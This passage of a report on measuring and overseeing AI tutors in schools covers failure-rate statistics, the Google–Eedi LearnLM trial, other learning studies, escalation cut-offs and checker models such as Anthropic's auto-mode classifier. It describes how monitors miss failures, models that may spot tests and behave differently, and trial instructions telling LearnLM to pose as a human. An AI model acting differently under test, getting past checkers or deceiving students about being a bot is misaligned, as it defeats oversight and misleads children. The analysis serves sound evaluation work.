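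The school's separate protection is the filter that sends worrying messages to the safeguarding lead. If the tutor and the filter each missed 7% of disclosures independently, both would miss about 0.5%, and the school could show 7% for each with about 40 clean tests instead of 600. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that separately built programs fail together more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are hard for all of them. For example, both the tutor and the filter could easily miss "It's better when mum works nights". The school should therefore run both on the same disclosures and count those that both miss, which again requires 600 tests.

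### What prior evidence and simulation can add

A school usually knows something about an agent before testing it, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results. But when a test has no failures, the result depends heavily on what the school believed beforehand. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for only a limited belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000", and then assume the worst distribution of failure rates that fits it.

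Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal g. Let p be the limit that the school has to demonstrate. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Take the 0.5% ceiling on missed disclosures, and suppose the school has some confidence that the tutor misses no more than 1 in 2,000.

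| Confidence before testing | Clean test disclosures needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 650 |
| 80% | About 350 |
| 90% | About 170 |

Good prior evidence can thus remove the need for most of the testing, but someone has to justify the 80% or 90%. A supplier's good record provides only limited support. Another formula from Littlewood and Strigini puts the chance that a company's next product meets the standard at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if all n of its earlier products did. After four good products, that chance is 83%, and the formula applies only if the new product is similar to the earlier ones.

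The strongest prior evidence comes from parts that are simple enough to check directly. Zhao and colleagues make this point about the systems that bring a driverless car to a safe stop, which may not need machine learning. The equivalent for a tutor is its access rights. If the tutor has no login for the school's record system, an engineer can confirm in an hour that it can't open another student's file there. That is better evidence than 150,000 sessions in which a tutor with access never opened such a file.

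Leaving out prior knowledge to be cautious can also lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that 95% upper bounds may backfire when used in later calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". If the school puts the trial's 0.083% into the cost formula, with a loss of £100,000 per severe failure, the expected loss is £41 million a year. That figure would justify almost any spending on review, but it is so high mainly because the trial was short. Using the top of the plausible range for a failure rate is sensible when the range is narrow, but when it runs from zero to 0.083%, the school needs better evidence before the formula can help.

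Simulation makes it easier to run a large number of tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that enough testing may be feasible for systems that engineers can test automatically or simulate realistically. A tutor partly fits this description because a second language model can simulate the student and produce a million messages without involving a child. The resulting failure rate measures how the tutor treats simulated students, as judged by whatever grades the replies.

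### Errors in the test itself

All these calculations assume that the test counts failures correctly. The audit of τ-bench that found problems in 24 of its 50 airline tasks is a bad case, but a much lower error rate is enough to spoil a test for rare failures. If 1% of the school's answer key is wrong, a tutor that never makes a mistake will appear to fail 1% of the time. A wrong answer in the key can also hide a failure if the tutor makes the same mistake. A teacher should check every reply that disagrees with the key before anyone counts it as a failure.

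For large tests, the grader will usually be another language model. Suppose the tutor fails in 0.1% of messages, and the grader catches 80% of the failures but wrongly flags 1% of good messages. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags 8 real failures and about 100 good messages. A teacher can check these flagged messages in about an hour. The grader misses the other two failures, so the school should divide its estimate of the failure rate by the detection rate. If the test finds no failures in n messages, the upper bound becomes 3/(0.8n) instead of 3/n.

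To measure the detection rate, the school can plant known failures among the messages. By the rule of three, a grader that finds all 60 planted failures may still miss up to 5% of such failures. Planted failures also tend to be more obvious than real ones. A grader built on the same model as the tutor may be wrong about the same things and approve the tutor's errors.

Human graders also miss errors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the later review for errors appears to have covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. Tutors had sent the other 2,691 unchanged, so nobody would have counted a mistake that a tutor overlooked in those while chatting to a student. If tutors noticed 80% of harmful messages, the bound rises from 0.083% to 0.10%, before adjusting for clustering.

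The students in a test can ask about different topics than the students who will use the tutor. Suppose the tutor fails on 5% of messages about inequalities and 0.1% of all others. If inequalities make up 2% of the test messages, the measured failure rate is about 0.2%. If they make up 10% of messages in real lessons, the rate there is about 0.6%, which is three times as high and roughly at the threshold. The school should therefore test the tutor on messages from real lessons, in the same proportions as students send them.

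Some differences are harder to correct by reweighting. In the UK trial, 2–11% of pupils at the schools spoke English as an additional language, below the national average. The software also gave the tutor each question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, which made its job easier than that of a tutor that has to work out the misconception itself. Rabanser and colleagues mention a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to help businesses. Internal assessments had judged it reasonably capable, but it regularly gave illegal advice, and ten journalists who asked it the same question got different wrong answers.

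A language model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, as some of the Princeton agents could from file names. An AI tutor might recognise a test if the simulated student spells everything correctly and never changes the subject. A school can hide its test messages among real ones, as exam boards do with pre-marked answers, by sending them through ordinary student accounts, at ordinary times, in words real students have used.

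Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. The UK trial used a model built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended in the trial's report for anyone repeating the work, has since been superseded too. The newer models may be better tutors, but the trial's 3,617 messages came from the older one. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that it hasn't except to run the software for a long time again.

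Frequent updates therefore limit what one school can show. If the supplier changes the model every three months, the example school's tutor sends 125,000 messages between updates. Even if somebody reads every one and finds nothing wrong, the upper bound is 24 in a million, eight times the threshold for severe failures. The count then starts again with the next update. A thousand such schools would together send a million messages in less than a day, so only the supplier, or an authority that pools the schools' records, could gather enough evidence in time.

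## How often AI tutors fail, and what their students learn

Few schools can afford all this testing, so most will rely on published studies of AI tutors. These studies find few factual errors, but far more messages that an experienced tutor would have written differently, and mixed effects on what students learn. In the trial that suppliers are most likely to cite, a qualified teacher checked every message before a student saw it.

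### The Google and Eedi trial

For seven weeks in May and June 2025, Google and the tutoring company Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15. The students already used Eedi's mathematics platform for an hour a week. Whenever a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 students, the help was a pre-written hint about the likely misconception. The other 74 got a one-to-one chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat either to a human tutor or to LearnLM, which drafted messages for a human tutor to check.

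The 17 tutors could approve a draft from LearnLM, edit it or write their own message, and they had to be willing to send the result as their own. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts and that the tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts with edits of one or two characters, nearly all of which removed or changed an emoji. The median edit changed 59 characters, or a few words.

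The researchers sorted the 926 edited or rewritten drafts by the tutor's main reason for the change:

- 44.3% changed the pacing, typically to let a student move on after finding the answer;
- 33.6% made the message clearer or fixed its context;
- 19.5% changed the tone.

All five tutors the researchers interviewed raised the pacing problem. LearnLM would tell a student her answer was right, ask her why, and keep asking after she had lost patience.

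A review after the trial found no harmful content and five factual errors. The researchers classed only one as mathematical, when LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. Another message contained the Chinese word for "triangle". The remaining three got the situation wrong, for instance by mentioning three numbers when there were two, or telling a student he had chosen "certain" when he had chosen "impossible".

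The resulting error rate of 0.14% is a lower bound, because the review covered only the drafts that tutors had changed. The paper describes an audit of all the messages, but its methods section and appendix show that the approved drafts were only counted. If the approved drafts contained errors as often as the changed ones did, there would be about 15 more errors, and the rate would be 0.54%. That estimate is probably too high, since a tutor who saw an error would normally have fixed it. Even so, it is just below the example school's threshold of 0.6%, so the trial's results on factual errors are good even on this assumption.

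Eedi's publicity is less precise than the paper. In its press release, Eedi claims "a full audit of all AI-generated messages" and says that tutors approved 82.3% of drafts with no or minimal edits. The share of the tutors' edits that changed more than ten characters is also 82.3%, which may be a coincidence. In its newsletter, Eedi reports no safeguarding issues in "over 3,000 conversations", but 3,617 is the number of messages. The learning analysis includes 467 sessions with LearnLM, so the newsletter's wording makes the trial seem almost eight times as large as it was.

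### How the definition of failure changes the result

The table applies six definitions of failure to the same drafts. The last column assumes that messages fail independently.

| What counts as a failure | Share of drafts | Sessions of 10 messages without one |
|---|---|---|
| A factual error found in the review | 0.14% | 98.6% |
| An edit for tone | 5.0% | 60% |
| An edit for clarity or context | 8.6% | 41% |
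| An edit for pacing | 11.3% | 30% |
| Any edit of more than two characters | 23.6% | 7% |
| Any edit | 25.6% | 5% |

Edits probably cluster, because a bored student will trigger several pacing edits in one session. If so, more sessions would be free of edits than the table suggests. But a tutor that looks almost perfect under the first definition would still need a person's help in most sessions under the last two.

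An edit arguably doesn't always show a failure. Some edits were a matter of taste, such as those over an extra emoji. The pacing edits are harder to judge. In one example, a student had found the right answer and LearnLM asked her to explain it in her own words. The tutor replaced the question with an explanation, which let the student move on. Many teachers would prefer LearnLM's version.

Bibi Groot, who led the study for Eedi, suspects that such questions are why students did well with LearnLM. According to Eedi's newsletter, she thinks the human tutors tended to diagnose a misconception and fix it as fast as they could, while LearnLM made students go over their own reasoning. If she is right, some of the tutors' edits removed the most useful part of the lesson. Other edits may have saved the session, because a student who has stopped reading learns nothing from a good question. The trial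 can't separate the harmful edits from the helpful ones, because no student received LearnLM's drafts unedited.

Benchmark designers have to make the same choice. *TutorBench* (Siegel, 2025) contains 1,500 tutoring conversations in six school subjects and 15,220 marking criteria. A critical criterion is worth 5 points and an ordinary one is worth 1, and a reply can lose 5 points for giving away the answer to a student who asked for a hint. Suppose a reply earns all 7 available points by meeting one critical criterion and two ordinary ones. If it also lost 5 points for giving away the answer, it would score 2 out of 7. A benchmark that checked only the mathematics would give both replies the same score.

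*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* found errors in about 7% of feedback on statistics exams, fifty times the rate in the Google and Eedi trial. At 7%, only about half of ten-message sessions would be free of errors. The statistics paper used a broader definition of error, which included anything that might confuse a beginner, and this explains part of the gap. Its model also had a harder task, because the students wrote their own answers instead of picking one of four options.

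What counts as failure in marking depends on how much human markers agree. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that three leading models graded more than 750 undergraduate essays and matched the human degree class about half the time. Human marking is also inconsistent, and candidates for an English language and literature qualification have a 52% chance of getting the definitive grade. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the models mark as well as people. The pattern of errors is more worrying than the rate, because the models often misjudged the best and the worst essays. A tutor with that fault would misjudge the students who are ready to move on and the ones who most need help.

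### Students who push for the answer

In the Google and Eedi trial, a teacher could step in when a student demanded the answer. Hazra and colleagues tested what models do when nobody does. Their benchmark has 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer dialogues in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They took ordinary problems and added a request that invites bad teaching, such as a demand for a shortcut. They then used GPT-5.2 to filter out single questions that didn't invite bad teaching.

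The rise in pedagogical harm from 17.7% to 77.8% was the largest change in any of the benchmark's 11 categories. Average harm across all categories rose by only 6 to 11 percentage points from single questions to dialogues. Every model had a harm rate above 60% in at least five categories on single questions, and in at least six in dialogues.

The type of harm also depended on the subject. In mathematics dialogues, the models undermined students' ability to check their own understanding in 92.8% of cases, but their ability to justify and question what they were told in only 26.0%, the lowest figure of the three subjects. A tutor tested on chemistry may therefore fail in different ways when it teaches algebra.

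Ten of the eleven models were open-weight, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and many commercial tutors now run on stronger models. But size alone did not solve the problem, since within the Qwen2.5 family the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one in some categories and worse in others.

These are failure rates for students who push for the answer. To estimate how often a tutor will fail in class, a school has to multiply them by the share of sessions in which its students push. If students pushed in 20% of the example school's 50,000 sessions a year, and the tutor taught badly in 77.8% of those, about 7,800 sessions a year would go badly. The 20% is a guess, but a school can replace it after a week by having a teacher read a sample of transcripts and count the students who ask for the answer more than once.

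### Which errors students notice

Without a supervisor, only the student can catch a wrong message before it does harm. Students would probably have noticed at least four of the five errors in the Google and Eedi trial, and been annoyed rather than misled by them. A student knows whether they chose "certain" or "impossible", and a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence is hard to miss.

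That may be reassuring about LearnLM, or it may only show which errors tutors catch. A tutor supervising several chats will spot a Chinese word more easily than a plausible but false explanation.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from older students. In this experiment, language models prepared students for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, and students could click a button to disagree with the answer to a practice problem. They disputed GPT-5.4 mini most, objecting to about 11% of the quantitative problems they answered. Nobody checked who was right, so the 11% includes cases where the student was wrong.

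The disputes seem somewhat informative, since models whose practice problems expert tutors preferred also drew fewer of them, with a rank correlation of 0.71 in the quantitative section. But the number of disputes doesn't measure how many errors went unchallenged. Most of these students were also aged 18 to 23, and a 14-year-old learning inequalities for the first time has less knowledge to check the tutor's answer against.

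Finding out which errors students miss requires planting some and observing how students respond. The experiment with planted misconceptions that Rowe and Schuwirth cite offers encouraging evidence that students recover over a whole course that includes other teaching. It does not show how many students noticed the errors at the time, or what would happen to students who have no other source for the topic.

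If parents agree beforehand, a school could run a small experiment in one afternoon to test whether students notice errors in an explanation. It would randomly give 60 students an explanation with one planted error and 60 others the correct version. It would count how many students in the first group object, then have both groups solve a problem in which the error matters. A teacher would explain the error to everyone before the lesson ends. The problem is needed because some students will notice the error but keep quiet, and they should still solve it correctly.

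If 12 of the 60 students objected, the noticing rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 32%. Students would not object to roughly 340 to 445 of the 500 factual errors the example tutor makes in a year. The estimate applies only to errors like the planted one, so the school should choose a false rule that sounds right, such as "you only reverse the inequality when the answer is negative".

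### Experiments on learning

A low error rate doesn't show that students learn anything. Two experiments, besides the Google and Eedi trial and StudentBench, help show whether they do. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 to high school students in Turkey. News Anyway reports that Megan Ennion, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, compared an AI tutor, human tutors and a search engine. A person checked the AI's messages in only one of the four experiments.

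| Experiment | Students | Did a person check the AI's messages first? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Eedi | 165, aged 13–15 | Yes, every message | The next few questions, usually minutes later |
| StudentBench | 2,383, mostly aged 18–23 | No | A test straight after one hour of tutoring |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000, in high school | No, though a teacher ran the lesson | An exam without AI |
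| Ennion | 149, aged 16–18 | No check reported | Effort, stress and problems attempted |

In the Google and Eedi trial, students tutored by LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision did at least as well as students tutored by a human alone. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' model.

| Share of students who… | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
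|---|---|---|---|
| got the same question right on a second try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

The third row is the best test of learning, because the student is working on a new topic without help. Supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors, but the interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the human tutors may have been slightly better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better.

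Eedi goes further in its press release, saying that the AI doubled the human tutors' impact, since supervised LearnLM beat the hints by about 10 points and human tutors beat them by about 4.5. But the interval for the human tutors' advantage runs from −0.7 to +9.7 points, so the ratio is very uncertain.

The comparison with hints also slightly overstates the benefit of tutoring. Students who cancelled a chat before it began got a hint instead, and the researchers counted them in the hint group. These students were probably less keen to learn. The cancellations don't affect the comparison between LearnLM and human tutors, because students didn't know which they would get.

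The researchers looked only at students who started the next unit on the same day. They acknowledge that they could not measure the effect of either LearnLM or human tutors over months, because they switched students between the two.

### StudentBench and tutoring without a supervisor

StudentBench is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can teach without a person checking it. Students took a 27-question test in mathematics or verbal reasoning, and later a second test with new questions. Between the tests, some spent an hour in a text chat with one of 13 AI tutors, others spent an hour on a video call with a human tutor, and a control group watched educational videos unrelated to the tests. The AI tutors ran on simple prompts with little other software.

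Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than the control group (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and two extra correct answers. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors (90% interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more). Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of tutoring are equivalent.

Equivalence here means that the whole interval lies within a margin of 4.09 points either way. That margin is generous because human tutoring beat the control by only about 6.7 points, so an AI tutor could lose more than half of that benefit and still count as equivalent. The interval is narrower than the margin, which suggests that AI tutoring loses at most about a third of the benefit. For verbal reasoning alone, the researchers could not establish equivalence even with this margin.

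The data on human tutors may also be limited. The researchers adjusted for each human tutor having taught several students, which left only 1.59 degrees of freedom. A few tutors therefore probably gave most of the human lessons, and confidence intervals based on so few people are unreliable.

The bigger limitation for judging reliability is that the result is an average, so StudentBench measures capability in the sense used earlier. Learning gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points, much larger than the 6-point benefit. A lot of that spread is luck on a short test, so the researchers couldn't tell which students a tutor had let down.

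The students were also unlike a class of 14-year-olds. Northcutt and colleagues invited about 70,000 students to take part and excluded sessions with low effort, very fast answers or frequent switching between browser tabs. These exclusions make sense for measuring how well a model can teach, but a school also has to teach students who behave this way.

### When correct messages don't produce learning

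Bastani and colleagues measured the same students during practice and again on an exam, with opposite results. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a version that gave hints instead of answers, for which teachers had supplied solutions and common mistakes. A third group had only books and notes.

| | Practice with help | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better than no AI | 17% worse than no AI |
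| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better than no AI | About the same as no AI |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer. A more accurate chatbot would not have fixed this, and might have made asking more attractive. The hints prevented most of the harm but didn't produce a clear gain on the exam.

Students who used the ordinary chatbot learned less but did not think they had. If a school asks students whether the tutor helps, their answers will therefore reflect how the practice session went rather than how much they learned. A supplier's charts of problems solved in the app have the same weakness.

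Ennion's experiment shows another gap between correct help and good teaching. She gave sixth-form students in England mathematics problems harder than those in A-levels, the exams they would take at 18. They worked in two 20-minute rounds with a human tutor, Khanmigo Lite (an AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy) or a search engine with its AI features switched off. The human and AI tutors were both supposed to guide students without giving answers. Ennion explains in the University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025) that she wanted to measure effort, perseverance, resilience and willingness to take on challenges.

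By the end of the second round, students with the AI tutor reported trying significantly harder than those with a human tutor. The students with a human tutor attempted the most problems, though, and their rating of the work's difficulty fell by 0.39 points on a five-point scale between rounds, compared with 0.16 for the AI group and 0.15 for the search group. Ennion thinks the chatbot kept students going without making the problems feel more manageable because chatbots are worse than human tutors at reading confusion and frustration. The tutors in the Google and Eedi trial made most of their pacing edits for much the same reason.

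Afterwards, 5.8% of students with a human tutor said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI tutor and 32% of those with the search engine. Lianhe Zaobao's *研究：AI辅导解数学难题与减压 效果不及真人教师* reports 154 valid questionnaires, and the percentages fit 3 of 52 students, 10 of 52 and 16 of 50. The gap between the human and AI tutors is therefore about seven teenagers at a single college. The type of help made no difference to whether students later chose harder problems.

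The AI tutor left students more stressed than a human tutor did, but less stressed than a search engine did, which is closer to what many of them have at home. The researchers call the AI tutor a possible "middle option" and recommend that teachers still oversee its use.

Another British study found a gap between accuracy and good teaching. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) describes AI mathematics teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. The researchers warned that evidence for AI tutors is lacking, although the government plans to provide them to disadvantaged students.

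Results can also depend on the students. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher. In one, a little practice with an AI tutor may have helped struggling middle school students with mathematics. In the other, an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades. The school should look for a trial with students of about the same age who used the tutor for the same purpose.

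The National Student Support Accelerator (2026), a Stanford centre that studies tutoring, cites a study in which 40–47% of students never logged in to their AI tutor. If a tutor produces a 6-point gain for students who use it and 45% never do, the average gain across the year group is 3.3 points. Schools can have students log in during lessons, but this doesn't ensure that they try. Susanna Loeb, who runs the centre, says in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Stanford SCALE Initiative) that no solid research shows that AI tutoring can work at scale in the United States.

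An AI tutor also has to beat cheaper software. No More Marking points out that textbooks and older tutoring programs make almost no errors, and argues that good sets of questions teach more than good explanations do. Eedi's staff, for example, write its hints in advance and can check each one. Supervised LearnLM beat those hints by about 10 points on the next topic. We don't know whether an unsupervised tutor would keep that lead, and a school that already has such software has reason to want a direct comparison.

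### From supervised results to unsupervised use

In the Google and Eedi trial, experienced teachers reviewed LearnLM's draft messages before students saw them. They sent three-quarters unchanged and edited or replaced the rest. *Research Notes*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, takes the results to suggest that AI "can function as a reliable instructional tool on its own". The approval rate gives this some support, but the learning results come from students whose AI tutor was supervised by teachers.

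Very few students could have had a session written entirely by LearnLM. At about eight messages per session, about 45 of the 467 sessions would have had no edits if each edit was independent of the others. Even if edits clustered in certain sessions and the real number was two or three times as high, the unedited sessions would be a biased sample, because tutors leave a conversation alone when it is going well.

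The tutors' edits also affected LearnLM's later drafts. When a tutor let a frustrated student move on, LearnLM's next draft responded to a student who was calm again. Without the edit, the student would have been getting angrier, and LearnLM's next message might have been worse. The 25.6% edit rate therefore measures how often drafts needed changes in conversations that tutors were already correcting. Drafts could need changes more often in conversations that nobody corrects.

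Even apart from the upper bound of 0.083% calculated earlier, the finding of no harmful content offers limited reassurance, because the reviewers looked for harm only in what LearnLM wrote. If a student had mentioned being afraid to go home and LearnLM had drafted only the next hint, the draft would have contained nothing harmful. In the trial, a teacher would have read the student's message and acted on it. None of the four experiments measured how often an AI tutor misses such a disclosure, although the example school set one of its strictest limits for this failure.

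Some of the trial's set-up would be unacceptable without the teacher. LearnLM's instructions gave it a human name and told it not to let students know it was a bot. One sample reply for rude students reminds them they are speaking to a real person. That claim was roughly true in the trial, because a real person approved each message and the students knew their tutors might use AI. In an unsupervised product, the claim would be a lie to a child, and in the EU it would probably break the rule that people must know when they are talking to an AI. The supplier would have to change the instructions, and students may behave differently with a tutor they know is a machine.

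Schools still have a strong financial incentive to remove the human supervisor. The researchers estimated from a small simulation that a session costs £1.00 with a human tutor alone and £0.86 with a tutor supervising LearnLM. Computing accounts for £0.0037 of the supervised cost, and nearly all the rest is the tutor's time. In StudentBench, the cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents for an hour, compared with $75 for a human. By these estimates, replacing a human tutor with supervised AI saves 14%, and using AI without a supervisor saves more than 99%.

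StudentBench gives the leap some support. Its tutors had no supervisor, and their students still learned nearly as much as those with human tutors, so a supervisor may add little for motivated adults who want to pass an exam. This result is a good reason to run the same experiment with children, but it can't replace that experiment. A one-hour session with a motivated 20-year-old leaves out most of the failures on the example school's list, such as wrong decisions about who moves on, errors in a student's record and missed signs of danger.

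In August 2026, a month before StudentBench appeared, the National Student Support Accelerator rated the effectiveness of AI-only tutoring as unknown. Education Week (2026) reports that there isn't much research on students who work with an AI without direct human oversight. Both rate human tutoring with AI support higher, saying it may be as good as human tutoring alone or better.

A larger British trial should at least show whether the gains last. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) registers an experiment that compares AI tutoring with human experts and measures progress on STAR Maths, a standardised test, at the start and end. In one group, the AI tutor will also have access to each student's past performance and misconceptions, which could show whether keeping a record helps. Schools that want to leave an AI tutor unsupervised will find the results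 useful only if some students receive the AI's messages without a teacher approving them first.

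## Choosing oversight for an agent below the threshold

An agent that fails too often to work unsupervised can still be useful if a person or a program catches enough of its failures before they do harm. The school should then judge it by its residual failure rate, the rate of failures that oversight misses.

Suppose the example school's tutor makes a factual error in 2% of its 500,000 messages a year, or 10,000 errors, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors she reads. The 2% error rate is about three times the rate at which review starts to pay for itself. Experiments on reviewers suggest that 80% is optimistic, but it makes the arrangements easy to compare.

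### Approving every message

The tutor drafts each message, and a human reviewer sends it, edits it or writes a new one. The reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, so 0.4% of messages, or 2,000 a year, still contain an error.

At £0.25 per message, this costs £125,000 a year, or £2.50 for a session of ten messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* estimates that a session with a human tutor costs £1.00, so a school that reviews this carefully could hire tutors for less. The trial's supervised sessions cost even less than that, so its tutors either cost less per hour or spent less time on each draft. Most of the tutors (82.4%) chose supporting several students at once as the AI's most useful feature. This may well be how such a scheme saves money, but it also divides the reviewer's attention.

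Approval can catch any failure that shows in a single message, and the adult who approves messages also sees what the student wrote. It works badly for failures that build up over many messages, such as three unnecessary weeks of fractions, and it misses anything the agent does without sending a message. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. In some incidents that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies, the agent completed a consequential action before anyone could react.

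### Escalating uncertain cases

With escalation, the tutor gives a confidence score for each draft. Drafts below a cut-off go to a person, and the rest go straight to the student. Suppose the least confident 20% of drafts contain 70% of the errors. Reviewers catch 80% of those, so

residual failure rate = 2% × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.88%

| Arrangement | Cost of review | Residual failure rate | Errors that reach students in a year |
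|---|---|---|---|
| No review | £0 | 2% | 10,000 |
| Escalate the least confident 20% | £25,000 | 0.88% | 4,400 |
| Review everything | £125,000 | 0.4% | 2,000 |

Escalation prevents 70% as many errors as full review for a fifth of the labour. However, the unreviewed drafts still have an error rate of 0.75%, slightly above the 0.625% at which review pays for itself, so by the cost formula the school should escalate more than 20% of drafts.

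All this depends on discrimination, which measures how well the tutor's confidence separates its right drafts from its wrong ones. The next table shows the effect of varying discrimination when the school escalates 20% of drafts. It assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong drafts follow bell curves of equal width.

| Discrimination | Share of errors in the least confident 20% | Residual failure rate |
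|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 82% | 0.69% |
| 0.84 | 70% | 0.88% |
| 0.77 | 57% | 1.09% |
| 0.57 | 28% | 1.55% |
| 0.50 (no better than chance) | 20% | 1.68% |

Two of these rows match models in the Princeton study, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.77 and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.57. If the tutor discriminated as poorly as the newer model, reviewers would catch only about 2,200 of the 10,000 errors. Reviewing a random fifth of the messages would catch almost as many.

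Even when a tutor's confidence scores separate correct from incorrect answers well on average, they still miss some errors, such as a false rule that the tutor applies confidently. A tutor that doesn't recognise a disclosure of abuse is also unlikely to report low confidence in its next hint.

Reviewers also have to be available when the drafts arrive. If thirty students each receive one message a minute, the tutor escalates six drafts a minute, which takes three reviewers at thirty seconds per draft. One of the agent-system failures Reid and colleagues list is oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. The school should decide in advance what a waiting student sees, such as a pre-written hint. Otherwise someone will be tempted to release the queued drafts unread.

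### Setting the cut-off

Researchers call this approach selective prediction. The model answers when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. Each confidence cut-off determines the coverage, which is the share of cases the model handles alone, and the error rate among those cases. In the example, the coverage is 80% and the error rate is 0.75%. The school marks a sample of drafts, works out both figures for each cut-off, and picks the cut-off that gives the highest coverage with an acceptable error rate.

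*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this to agents that audit patients' medical records. The researchers choose the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on new cases. They need the second set because a cut-off chosen from many candidates will look better on the cases used to choose it than on others.

In a test of 16 agents on 750 cases, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, so a buyer comparing accuracy would have seen no real difference. But to meet a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A school should use the same method with a higher target, because 76% still allows almost a quarter of the audits to be wrong.

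Chatrath and colleagues add that saved results are enough to evaluate a policy only if people review finished work. In tutoring, a correction changes what the student writes next, so the school can't fully work out the effect of escalation from old transcripts. It has to test the cut-off in real or simulated sessions.

Conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed, adds a statistical guarantee. The school marks n messages and counts how many are both wrong and above the cut-off, so that nobody would have reviewed them. Call that number k. A stricter cut-off can only reduce k. The school picks the least strict cut-off for which

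(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest share of wrong, unreviewed messages it will accept. The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next message is also wrong and unreviewed.

With 2,000 marked messages and α at 0.5%, k can be at most 9. A tutor that errs in 2% of messages makes about 40 errors in the sample, so the cut-off must send at least 31 of them to a reviewer. With a discrimination of 0.84, that requires escalating about 27% of drafts. Marking the sample costs £500.

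The guarantee holds on average over many such samples, so one school's cut-off may do somewhat worse. It also requires new messages to resemble the marked ones. Changing the model breaks this condition, as does moving from brackets to inequalities. Because messages in one session resemble each other, the school should take each marked message from a different session. Reviewers' own mistakes add to the residual error rate, which is about 0.76% if they miss a fifth of the 31 errors.

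The method can't help with very rare failures. Even if k is zero, the school needs at least 1/α − 1 marked messages, which is about 333,000 for a limit of 3 in a million.

### A second model as checker

A second model can read every draft for a tiny fraction of a reviewer's wages. *EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) builds such a checker into a tutor for beginner programmers. The system splits each draft into separate claims and finds the three most relevant passages of course material for each one. A separate model then estimates whether any of those passages supports the claim. If more than 20% of the claims lack support, the tutor writes a new draft. If the new draft also fails, the tutor declines to answer and gives the student some guidance.

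On 600 test questions, 4.9% of the claims in EduGuard's answers were unsupported. The figure nearly doubled without the checker, and a separate model checked the answers better than the tutor's own model did. The checker was built to remove much the same errors that this figure counts, so some of this improvement is unsurprising. A stricter limit on unsupported claims reduced errors further but also rejected too many acceptable answers.

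The whole system did less well at preventing poor teaching. When the course rules allowed only a hint, it still gave away the solution 9.8% of the time.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that decides whether the company's coding agent may run a command. A fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage rechecks flagged actions, reducing false alarms to 0.4%. The complete checker missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

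At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the school would block about 2,000 good messages a year. At 8.5%, it would block about 42,000, enough for students to notice.

The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, because a plausible justification could sway the checker. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A tutor's checker could easily make the same mistake if a student wrote, "My teacher said I can see the answers."

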